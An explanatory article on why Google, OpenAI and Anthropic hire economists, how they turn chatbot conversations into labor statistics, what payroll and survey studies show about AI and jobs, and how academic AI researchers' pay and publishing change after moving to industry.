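Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they hire economists to give decision-makers better data. Michael Appel, a Google spokesperson, and Ronnie Chatterji of OpenAI both said this in July 2026. According to Tiku, Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said on a podcast in May that Anthropic's research helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

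Observers see more self-interest in the hiring. Tiku linked it to public anxiety and a political backlash. Many members of Congress worry that AI could wipe out jobs, and Pew's July figure of 49 percent "very concerned" suggests many voters are uneasy too. She also noted that a professor brings a company some of the authority of an outside expert. A Senate committee would find it harder to discount a claim that mass unemployment is unlikely if it came from a Stanford professor on leave than if it came from an AI company's lobbyist.

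Both kinds of motive can be real, and it isn't obvious which findings would suit a company. Lawmakers would like to hear that AI helps people do their jobs. Businesses considering AI agents, or investors considering shares, may prefer to hear that AI does work people used to do. In October, when observers thought Anthropic might list on the stock market within weeks, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

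Outside researchers quickly questioned the motives behind that study, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. The share of entry-level technical hires had fallen from nearly 30 percent to 9 percent since March 2025. A fast-growing company can hire more entry-level workers even as their share falls. For example, 30 percent of 200 hires is 60 people, while 9 percent of 1,000 is 90. A gloomy finding about jobs can also serve as advertising for the product, so publishing one is weaker evidence of independence than Clark's remark suggests.

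A company can get some of an economist's authority without hiring the economist full-time. David Autor of MIT, a leading scholar of technology and work, has a three-year visiting fellowship at Google, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*. OpenAI announced a 12-month collaboration among Chatterji, Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute to study AI's effects on productivity and jobs. Anthropic also funds outside research, according to its economics team's web page, *Economics*. A full-time employee adds mostly time, and closer access to the usage data behind most of the companies' published economic research.

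### How a conversation becomes a percentage

All three companies turn conversations into statistics in roughly the same way. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, describe Google's version in detail. Alex Imas is one of the coauthors, although the conversations date from April, before he announced his move. The main steps are:

1. Software removes names and other personal details, and an AI model sorts the conversations into work and non-work.
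2. The model summarizes each conversation and groups similar summaries into clusters. Google throws out any cluster with fewer than ten users.
3. The model matches each work cluster to a task in O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation.
4. Researchers count how many conversations fall under each task and occupation, and report the shares.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 conversations, 200 of them about work. In ten of those 200, someone asks for help replying to an angry customer. The model matches these ten to the task of resolving complaints, which O*NET lists under customer service representatives. The researchers then report that 5 percent of work conversations belong to customer service.

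The method assigns an occupation based on the task, so the people who asked may not work in customer service. One could be a dentist with an unhappy patient. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs.

The percentages are also shares of conversations rather than of working hours. Anthropic studied 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude, and data analysis made up 33.7 percent of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the company estimated that researchers spend 27.6 percent of their time on data analysis. Those two figures are fairly close, but the gap could be wider in other jobs. A nurse, for example, might ask a chatbot three questions about paperwork during a shift spent almost entirely with patients.

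Each company also uses its own AI for the sorting. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) said it asks Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts. Google had people check some of the labels and tested its sorting on invented conversations whose correct category it knew, though these are probably tidier than real ones. Outsiders can't easily repeat the sorting because the companies, with good reason, keep the conversations private.

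### Does AI help workers or replace them?

Google sampled 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. They came from the Gemini chatbot, AI Mode in Google Search, and the API, which lets developers build Gemini into their own software. Work made up only 14 percent of the use outside the API, but Iscenko and colleagues found work use in 68 percent of occupations, which together employ about 88 percent of American workers.

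An occupation counts as using Gemini if as few as 50 users worldwide appear in the sample doing its tasks. In the median occupation with any use, people used Gemini for 21 percent of the tasks. A task needs at least 25 users to count, so more tasks would probably count in a larger sample. Google's conclusion that AI use is broad but shallow is plausible, though both numbers depend partly on the thresholds the researchers chose.

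The finding that AI mostly assists workers comes from a different measure, how much of a task people tried to hand over. In non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design or testing a hypothesis, they tried to hand over a whole task in fewer than 10 percent of conversations. More often they wanted a partial draft, a review, ideas or information.

Non-routine cognitive work accounts for almost 65 percent of the work interactions. Under 10 percent of those are attempts at automation, or fewer than seven of every 100 work interactions. The 10 percent figure doesn't cover the other 35, which include the routine work that is usually easiest to automate. If people handed over the whole task in half of those 35, attempts at automation would make up about 24 percent of all work interactions.

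Google also left out the content of paid API use, including use by companies through its cloud service. A company running an agent with nobody typing would probably do so through the API. Iscenko and colleagues list this gap among their limitations, and they say the data can't show whether AI is holding down entry-level hiring. They also write that they found no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, but data like these would be unlikely to contain such evidence even if displacement had started.

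Anthropic's numbers look very different from Google's. In its data for November 2025, 45 percent of conversations on Claude's website were automation and 52 percent were augmentation, in which the person worked together with Claude. Among businesses using the API, automation was 75 percent. TechInformed compared these figures with Google's and warned that the two companies define automation differently.

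A good part of the gap between "under 10 percent" and "45 percent" may come from definitions. If someone asks a chatbot to edit an email and then tells it to make the email more casual, Anthropic counts that as automation, because the person gives instructions and feedback while the AI does the editing. Google would probably count the same exchange as review and refinement, and therefore as help for a worker. The effect on employment is the same either way, and neither number is an estimate of jobs lost.

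### Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's job titles

Anthropic published the latest edition of its Economic Index in June 2026. Earlier editions used samples from a single week, but this one samples conversations every day. Anthropic (2026) sorted them by what Claude produced:

- explanations: 17 percent
- documents and reports: 15 percent
- guidance: 11 percent

Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends.

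Work conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations used more computing power. Typical conversations in the top third of occupations by wage used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes, as those in the bottom third. Users also wrote about 1.5 times as many messages. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is complementing people's work in the most valuable tasks. Knowing which work uses the most tokens would also be useful to Anthropic because it charges many of its customers by the token.

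The June edition also has a new survey, in which about 9,700 people let Anthropic link their answers to their use of Claude. Ten percent thought they would likely lose their job within a year. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60 percent. People who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

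About 30 percent of the survey's respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions. Someone who has lost a job to AI has less reason to use Claude for work and could easily fall below that cutoff, so a survey of active users is likely to make AI's effects look somewhat better than they are.

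OpenAI's most recent study of work has the advantage of starting from a person's stated job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, took more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users who had given their role when they signed up for a business account. The messages came from the same people's individual accounts. The sample covers eight groups of occupations, including engineering, design, sales and law. ChatGPT sorted the messages into three categories:

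- generic tasks, such as writing an email: 61.5 percent
- tasks from the user's own occupation: 21.8 percent
- tasks from another occupation: 16.8 percent

Excluding generic messages, 43.5 percent (16.8 ÷ 38.6) concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's, such as when a designer asks ChatGPT for advertising copy, a marketing task. Among designers, the share was 75 percent.

This finding suggests that the usual method can mislead readers about who uses AI. Google's procedure would file the designer's request under marketing, and a reader might conclude that marketers use AI heavily. Anthropic's survey had a similar mismatch, with managers making up 23 percent of respondents but management tasks only 4 percent of sessions. OpenAI's approach is also limited, because designers may always have written some of their own copy, and Chin and Richmond can't tell how people would have divided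 the work without AI. They say the study doesn't estimate effects on employment.

In August, OpenAI added country-by-country figures for April to June. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. The figures exclude accounts that organizations manage. In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), Chatterji compared ChatGPT to the internet, which most people use at work to find information or help with a decision. The August figures are consistent with his comparison, since someone who asks for a draft still has to decide what to do with it. But comparing ChatGPT to looking things up becomes less reassuring as it does more of the work.

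### Forecasts need theory as well

Lawmakers want to know about the next few years, which usage data don't cover. The senior economists may be most useful to the companies for working out what could happen in that period. Anton Korinek and colleagues wrote the technical report behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030.

The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI can leave a task unchanged, help a person do it, or take it over, and it can create new tasks. Visitors enter how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they think businesses will use it, and the model calculates growth, wages and unemployment.

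In one AI company's scenarios where growth at most doubles, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise, depending on the industry. If growth is faster than ever before, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions the visitor enters, which can't be taken from records of past conversations. The economists have to judge which tasks can replace each other and how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, so their judgment matters more here than in a count of conversations. Those assumptions probably deserve more attention than the forecast unemployment rate.

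### The worker who isn't in the chat log

Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left the company in May 2026. While there, she pushed it to share data on how people use ChatGPT, but she came to think that such data are a poor guide to job losses. When policymakers approached her at an AI summit in India in February, she had to explain that a worker's conversation with ChatGPT shows only part of what is happening. She told Tiku that watching a company redesign its workflow can show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose the job to an AI agent, which usage data can't.

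Suppose an American insurer pays a call center abroad for 50 workers who answer customers' questions about claims. Each worker asks a chatbot for help with the wording 20 times a month and edits every reply before sending it. The insurer then builds an agent, using a paid API, that answers most questions by itself. It cuts the contract to ten workers. The chatbot company's records show:

- before: 1,000 conversations a month, all collaborative
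- after: 200 conversations a month, all collaborative

The automation share is zero in both months, even though 40 people have lost their work. The drop from 1,000 to 200 doesn't show that loss either, because the workers might have switched to a competitor's chatbot.

Google's data wouldn't include the agent's activity because they leave out the content of paid API use. Anthropic does classify API traffic, so it might notice a surge in automated replies about insurance claims. But it couldn't tell from the traffic whether the agent had replaced 40 people, replaced older software or started answering questions that customers used to give up on. That evidence is in the insurer's budget and its contract with the call center.

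Usage data can also mislead in the other direction. A translator who hands whole documents to an AI and checks the results would appear in the data as automation. But if lower prices triple the number of clients, the translator may be busier than before.

Job titles also don't show how much of an economist's work AI could do, as Furman argues from experience in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and also worked at the National Economic Council (NEC), which hire similar people, especially in junior posts. Junior CEA staff mostly analyze data and write, and Furman thinks AI could now do most of that. Junior NEC staff spend much more of their time running meetings and building coalitions, so he thinks they are safer. A measure that gave both groups the same score because they are all economists would miss this difference.

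Mishkin also told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future where AI replaces every worker, and neglect less dramatic harms. An employer might use AI to restructure its workforce, or jobs might remain but get worse. The insurer's ten remaining workers, for example, might now handle only the angriest customers.

### Asking the employers

Anthropic has since done something close to what Mishkin recommended. For *Working with AI*, published on November 23, 2026, its researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. They asked how the companies were reorganizing work, which chat logs don't show.

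Two-thirds of the companies, or about 39, said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents.

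Other sources also describe effects on outsourced workers like the one Mishkin discusses. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine of the companies cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that offshore contractors were affected first. A company can let a contract expire without announcing layoffs.

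These interviews are probably better evidence about jobs than millions of classified conversations, but they have obvious weaknesses. All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the two-thirds figure doesn't necessarily apply to American employers as a whole. Managers may also be more willing to tell a supplier that they have slowed hiring than that they have fired people. And executives may prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI rather than admit that sales are weak.

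### What payroll records and household surveys show

Economists outside the companies can study employment directly. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, which show how many people of each age work in each occupation every month.

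The first edition of Stanford's "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", from August 2025, compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in its sales, it found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Stanford published an update in August 2026, and Furman cited it as a sign of very difficult issues in "certain pockets of the labor market".

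The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, relies mainly on the US government's monthly household survey. Its October 14, 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations in the economy had changed, but not in a way that clearly followed AI's arrival.

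These results conflict less than they seem to. Neither group has found a general collapse in employment. Yale looks for effects across the whole workforce, and Stanford found them in a small part of it. Suppose the most exposed occupations employ 10 million people, of whom 1 million are aged 22 to 25. A 13 percent fall in employment among the young would be 130,000 jobs, or 1.3 percent of all employment in those occupations. If companies hired 130,000 more experienced people instead, the total wouldn't change. The government's survey covers about 60,000 households a month, so it includes few young people in any one occupation and could easily miss a change of this size.

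Slower hiring is also hard to see in unemployment figures. A graduate who would have become a programmer may take a job in a shop or stay at university. The survey would then count the graduate as a shop worker or a student, not an unemployed programmer.

Economists mainly disagree about whether AI caused the fall in employment among young workers. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic. Stanford's method controls for a bad year at a particular firm, but a firm that needs to shrink may stop hiring juniors first, with or without AI. Anthropic's interviews support the AI explanation, since managers gave it themselves. Iscenko and colleagues describe a study by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, whose results fall between Stanford's and Yale's. It found no systematic rise in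 unemployment among exposed workers, but possible signs that companies were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations.

AI's effect on pay is less clear. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work at the investment firm Apollo, combined Anthropic's usage data with wages in 321 occupations. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations had declined by 6.7 percent since 2023, but found no detectable effect on employment. In 2025, Stanford researchers had found that the effect showed up more in employment than in pay.

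Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among service workers. That would be surprising if AI were the cause, because service workers are a small part of Claude's users and seem to use AI the least. Low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, and the end of that boom may explain part of the result.

Neither the payroll records nor the household survey would include the insurer's 40 workers, because they live abroad and work for a contractor. Of these studies, only Anthropic's interviews included cases like theirs.

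## What happens to pay, papers and patents when academics move to industry?

The economists who joined AI companies in 2026 moved too recently for a study of payroll records to show how the move affected them, so the best evidence is about AI researchers, mainly computer scientists, who moved to industry before 2022. After moving, they earned more, patented more and published far less than similar researchers who moved to another university.

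### Matching papers to paychecks

Akcigit and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies mostly identified researchers' employers from their papers, so they lost track of the many people who stopped publishing after joining companies. Wage records avoid this problem because employers report wages to the government every quarter, whether or not the employee publishes.

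The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large free database that lists an author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address. Because a name like J. Smith could belong to hundreds of people, the researchers searched Census Bureau files for people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. They then checked which of these people had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. This identified the author in 63 percent of cases.

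The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. In these figures, a person counted as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision and data science. They were in academia if their highest-paid job was at a college, university or business school, and in industry if it was anywhere else. Academia therefore includes many doctoral students and part-time teachers as well as professors, and industry includes hospitals as well as technology companies.

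### The pay gap

The table shows yearly pay, adjusted for inflation to 2015 dollars. "Top 1 percent" means the pay of someone who earns more than 99 percent of the group, so a few people earned much more than these amounts.

| Group | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry, top 1 percent | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| AI researchers in academia, top 1 percent | $301,000 | $392,000 |
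| AI researchers in industry, top 10 percent | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| AI researchers in academia, top 10 percent | $183,500 | $185,700 |
| All scientists in industry, top 1 percent | $835,100 | $1,254,000 |
| All scientists in academia, top 1 percent | $398,900 | $528,600 |

At the top 1 percent level, the pay gap between industry and academia grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million for AI researchers. For scientists in all fields, it grew by about two-thirds, from $436,200 to $725,400. (The paper puts this increase at 75 percent because it rounds the salaries first.) In 2001, the best-paid AI researchers in industry earned less than the best-paid scientists in industry overall. Most of the premium for AI appeared after 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and technology companies began competing for people who could build similar systems.

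These figures include income from vested shares and exercised options. They leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the share price, so they probably understate what the best-paid people in industry made. They also end well before the pay packages of 2025.

Average pay for AI researchers in academia fell by 22 percent after inflation, partly because the growing field took in more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn little. The figure therefore doesn't show how much professors' own pay changed. Faculty pay across all subjects fell by less than 1 percent over the same period, according to government figures.

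The gap also doesn't measure the raise a typical professor would get by moving. A professor in the top 1 percent of academic pay might be an ordinary earner at a technology company, and some of industry's best-paid researchers have never been professors. Estimating the raise requires data on the same people before and after they move.

### Who leaves, and how many come back?

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from about 2.2 percent around 2010 to 3.4 percent by 2021. Most of the increase came from people under 40, whose rate rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent, while the rate for those 40 and over rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent.

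Many of the younger leavers weren't giving up a professorship. A doctoral student who had published a paper, earned wages as a teaching assistant and then joined Google after graduating would count as leaving academia. The rate for people 40 and over is therefore a better guide to how often professors leave. But leavers over 45 were much less likely than those under 30 to join information companies, and tended to go into health care.

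After 2017, younger researchers moved more often to large, established firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed at about 2.6 percent. The paper links the change to the transformer, an AI model design that Google researchers published in 2017. It worked best with the huge amounts of data and computing power that large companies had. But Google, founded in 1998, reached the 20-year threshold in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google being newly counted as established. OpenAI and Anthropic are still excluded because they are less than 20 years old.

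About 70 percent of those who left for industry were still there five years later. Most of the others had presumably returned to a university, so more people came back than "brain drain" suggests. But the figure doesn't separate professors who returned to their old posts from recent graduates who took a first academic job after two years at a company.

### Second jobs

Some academics work for companies without leaving their universities. From 2001 to 2016, 9.9 percent of AI researchers whose main job was in academia also had a job outside it. From 2017 to 2021, 11.5 percent did, and the share of AI researchers' earnings from second jobs rose from 6.3 to 7.6 percent. Among researchers in all fields, both figures barely changed.

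These numbers exclude most consulting, because companies report consulting fees on a different tax form from wages. If Anthropic paid Korinek for his year on its advisory panel, for example, the payment probably wouldn't have appeared in data like these. The records also stop in 2021, so we can't use them to check whether Bari is right that double appointments have become rarer since ChatGPT came out.

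### Before and after the move

Akcigit and colleagues used an event study to measure what changes when a researcher moves from academia to industry. This method compares people's outcomes with those of a comparison group, year by year, before and after an event. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and the data cover the three years before and after each move.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who joined companies with researchers of the same age, in the same field and in the same year, who moved from one university to another. People who change jobs often get a raise wherever they go, so a comparison with researchers who did not move would have mixed the effect of joining a company with the effect of changing jobs at all.

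For example, say one researcher goes from four papers a year to two after joining a company, and another goes from four to five after changing universities. The first writes 50 percent as many papers as before, and the second writes 125 percent as many. Since 50 ÷ 125 = 0.4, the method would estimate that moving to industry cuts output by 60 percent, although the first researcher's output fell by only half.

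The statistical model gives its answers as natural logarithms of such ratios. The exponential function, written exp, turns them back into percentages. Three years after the move, the results were:

- papers per year: exp(−1.04) − 1 = 65 percent fewer
- patents per year: exp(1.84) − 1 = 530 percent more
- earnings: exp(0.49) − 1 = 63 percent higher

The drop in papers grew from 25 percent in the year of the move to 49 percent a year later and 59 percent the year after that, probably in part because work from the old job was still coming out at first. The earnings advantage also grew, from 34 percent in the year of the move. Among scientists in all fields, it was only 23 percent after three years.

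Some of these researchers stopped publishing altogether after moving to industry. Before the move, 65 percent published at least one paper a year. Three years after it, that share had fallen by 30 percentage points relative to the comparison group. This is a drop of nearly half, although the paper calls it one-third.

The 530 percent increase in patents looks so large because researchers who moved to industry had few patents to begin with. They went from an average of 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, to about 0.38, or one every two to three years. Over the same period, their papers fell 65 percent, from 2.09 a year to about 0.73, so they lost about four papers for each patent they gained. The patent estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 1,700 percent. For papers, the plausible range is a fall of 57 to 71 percent.

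A rise in patents doesn't necessarily mean that people invented more. Large companies employ lawyers who look for things to patent, while a professor with the same idea might just publish it. A patent discloses the invention, but it also lets the owner stop others from using it.

### How much of the drop did the move cause?

People who move may differ from those who don't, so a later difference between them may have a cause other than the move. The event study removes much of this selection problem. It compares each researcher with their own past, which accounts for some people having always written more than others. It also cancels out changes that affected everyone of the same age in the same field. Both groups changed jobs, so the results don't just reflect the kind of person who is willing to move. The two groups' publishing had followed similar trends before the moves.

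A researcher's change of plans is harder to account for. Someone who has grown tired of writing papers may look for a company job for that reason, and would have published less in any job. The estimate would wrongly attribute that decline to the move. Akcigit and colleagues left out the year just before each move, when people may already be winding down their research, but some will have changed their plans earlier.

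Part of the gap may also come from the comparison group doing unusually well. A temporary researcher who leaves one university to become an assistant professor at another may get their own laboratory, students and grants, and their output might then rise. The 65 percent is therefore better read as the difference between taking a company job and taking another university job than as the fall in output a company should expect from a new recruit.

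Before they moved, researchers who joined industry also published less than those who changed universities, at 2.09 papers a year compared with 3.39. They earned less too, about $57,000 a year compared with about $90,000. These annual amounts assume that the study reports quarterly pay, as the size of its figures suggests. Many of those who joined industry were probably doctoral students or recent graduates, since few professors earn $57,000. A 63 percent gain would raise that salary to about $93,000, far less than the pay of the star researchers in the news.

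### The missing papers

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) examines the same shift with different data. The researchers took about 150,000 people who had published at 89 computer science conferences, which matter more than journals in that field, and linked them to their online career profiles. Much of the analysis covers moves to six "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

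The share of PhD graduates working at a top firm three years after finishing rose from 5 percent for those who finished in 2005 to 11 percent for those who finished in 2020. The share on the tenure track fell from 26 to 15 percent.

The study also tested whether publishing a paper helps someone get hired. Able researchers would probably publish more and get more offers, so a link between the two doesn't show that publishing helps. But one leading AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), releases the papers it rejects along with the referees' ratings. Papers with very high or very low ratings have predictable results, but for those in the middle, the decision depends a lot on which editor handles the paper, so accepted and rejected authors can be very similar.

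Miserocchi and colleagues compared almost 6,000 accepted authors with about 12,000 rejected ones. All of them submitted for the first time between 2017 and 2020 and weren't already at a top firm. The comparison gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in age, education, job history and ratings, so an author whose paper narrowly missed acceptance counted much more than one whose paper every referee disliked.

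Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and recent graduates in temporary research posts, at 9.4 points after three years. It was only about 2 points for people in longer-term academic jobs. Even after the weighting, the accepted papers had slightly higher average ratings, so some of the effect may come from better research.

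Acceptance made male students and recent graduates more likely to join top firms, but made their female peers more likely to get a tenure-track job. This could help explain why women's share of AI researchers rose much faster in academia than in industry, which Akcigit and colleagues also found.

The estimate of missing papers comes from a separate comparison of researchers who moved to a top firm with those who moved into a tenure-track job. Five years later, those at top firms were publishing 46 percent fewer AI papers and 65 percent fewer papers in other areas of computer science than the tenure-track group. Scaling up these differences, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers every year.

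The total is large because so many people moved. Before moving, a researcher bound for a top firm published an average of 0.21 AI papers a year at these conferences. Moving reduced that by about 0.1 of a paper a year, so a loss of 1,050 papers a year would require more than 10,000 such researchers. If the calculation counts each author separately, a paper that three of them would have written together could count as three missing papers.

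Miserocchi and colleagues are cautious about the total because researchers heading for top firms were already increasing their output faster than the others before they moved. The estimate is too high if those researchers were publishing more in order to get hired, since the pace wouldn't have lasted, and too low if they would have kept speeding up at a university.

The tenure-track comparison may also exaggerate the loss, because people who need papers to get tenure have an unusually strong incentive to publish. But the study's results are fairly close to those of Akcigit and colleagues, who used different records and compared researchers with a broader group of academics. Publications fell by more than half in both studies, so the evidence for a large drop is much stronger than for any exact percentage.

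Within AI, the losses were smallest in language processing, where companies had computing power and data that universities couldn't match. Outside AI, the areas with large declines included databases, security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues worry about the loss of independent research on whether robots behave safely.

### Better papers or worse ones?

Counting papers would overstate the loss if researchers at companies publish less but more useful work. Miserocchi and colleagues found some support for this. Researchers who moved to top firms became less likely to publish anything that other papers cited. But they became about 50 percent more likely to produce AI research among the most cited tenth, though this chance rose only from 0.8 to about 1.2 percent a year. Their chance of producing highly cited work in other areas of computer science fell.

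*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers in industry published less than academics but received about twice as many citations. Companies may hire people whose work is already widely cited, so this doesn't show that working in industry made their research better. The academic impact of researchers who moved to industry showed signs of stagnating after they moved.

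The paper offers two explanations. Companies may direct researchers toward specialized development that is less relevant to outsiders, or the researchers may suffer "industry burn-out" and become less productive. A company could deal with burn-out by giving people more time for open-ended research, but a company that needs specialized work has little reason to pay for anything else.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers, is more pessimistic. It found that people's research tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved to industry.

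These results can partly be reconciled if companies produce a few very influential papers, such as the one on the transformer, while their typical paper gets less attention than its authors' university work did. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since thousands of researchers may cite a company's paper because they use its software, even if the paper contains no surprising idea. The evidence is strong that people publish less after moving, but mixed on whether the papers they still publish are worse.

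Studies also differ on whether companies take the most productive academics. The 2025 paper found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than average researchers ten years into theirs.

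The two groups in that comparison differ in both age and citations, so neither difference alone makes someone 100 times more likely to leave. The ratio also doesn't measure how common such moves are. For example, it would be 100 if 5 percent of the young stars and 0.05 percent of the veterans left in a year.

Akcigit and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who left for industry had published less than those who changed universities. But they counted papers rather than citations, and included every kind of employer outside academia. Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that scholars with fewer but more influential papers were more likely to move. A company hiring someone for one important idea may not care how many other papers they have written.

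### What happened to the students

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied what happened to students when AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They used LinkedIn to find 211 professors who had left, of whom 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. About a third (70) kept a university affiliation. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018.

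Gofman and Jin then looked at 432 AI start-ups whose founders had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. Fewer members of a graduating class founded AI companies when their university had lost a larger share of its tenured AI professors four to six years before they graduated. A fairly large increase in departures (one standard deviation) was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders. Those who did start companies raised 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million.

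The timing suggests that the effect arises because students miss the chance to take the departed professor's course. A professor who leaves four to six years before a class graduates has often gone before those students arrive. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, probably because the students had already learned something from the professor. Departures of untenured professors also had no clear effect.

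Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations. A general decline at the universities should have reduced start-ups of every kind, but their graduates founded as many other software and internet companies as before. A local slump is unlikely to be the cause, because 87 percent of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university. The universities kept attracting doctoral students with prestigious fellowships, so the best applicants didn't seem to be going elsewhere.

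These checks make it more likely that the professors' departures mattered, but the study isn't an experiment. The average university produced fewer than one AI founder a year, so a handful of people could affect the results. The study also looks only at founding companies, so it doesn't show how much the departures hurt students who joined established companies or became researchers, if at all.

### Do these results apply to economists on leave?

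None of these studies covers economists who join AI companies in particular. The closest result covers scientists in all fields. Those who moved to industry earned 23 percent more afterward than those who changed universities. The scientists probably include some economists, though they would be a small part of the group.

An average full professor of economics earns roughly $321,000 in a full year. Adding 23 percent gives about $395,000, near the top of Anthropic's advertised range, and adding the 63 percent for AI researchers instead gives about $523,000. Neither number is a reliable estimate for a famous professor in 2026, because most people in the data were less senior and the moves in the event study took place by 2018, when AI companies were worth far less than they are now.

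The finding about patents hardly applies to economists, because they seldom invent things that a company can patent. An economist without patents may still have stopped sharing findings publicly, since a company could keep them in an internal memo that no public database would record.

The main problem with applying the 65 percent drop in papers to these economists is that they are on leave. To be sure that people had really changed sectors, Akcigit and colleagues included only those who spent about four years in academia before the move and about four in industry after it. A professor who took two years' leave and then returned wouldn't be in the event study. The drop is therefore a better guide to what might happen if Jones, Korinek or Imas stays in industry than to the effect of a short visit.

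If the 70 percent figure held for the seven recruits known to be on leave, about five would stay in industry and two would return. Many people in the study never had a permanent job to go back to, so more of these professors may return, unless they stay for their stock grants.

The effects on hiring were strongest for students and recent graduates, and people 40 and over rarely left. Tenured professors don't need more papers to keep their jobs, so they might have published less than tenure-track researchers even if they had stayed. Taking a company job might therefore reduce the number of papers they publish by less than the computer science results suggest, though it could reduce it by more if they are among the most productive people in their field.

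The economists' new jobs are also unusual because publishing is part of the work. Many of the computer scientists in these studies helped build products, and a paper could help a competitor. The economists write for the public, but company reports like the Gemini study that Imas coauthored often don't appear in the databases that count conference papers and journal articles. An economist could therefore release a long report every few months and still seem to have stopped publishing. These reports usually don't go through the outside review that a journal requires.

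Counting journal articles over the next two years would be misleading because journals publish slowly, and work that Jones or Korinek finished at a university may keep appearing until 2028 or later. By then, both will probably have decided whether to go back.

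## Can economists employed by an AI company publish what they find?

Economists at AI companies publish a good deal, including some findings that reflect badly on AI. But their employers decide what they can publish, and no company is known to have promised its economists that they can publish whatever they find. Former employees and one political insider have described research that companies blocked or made hard to publish. The risk looks real, but most of these accounts are anonymous or short on detail, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

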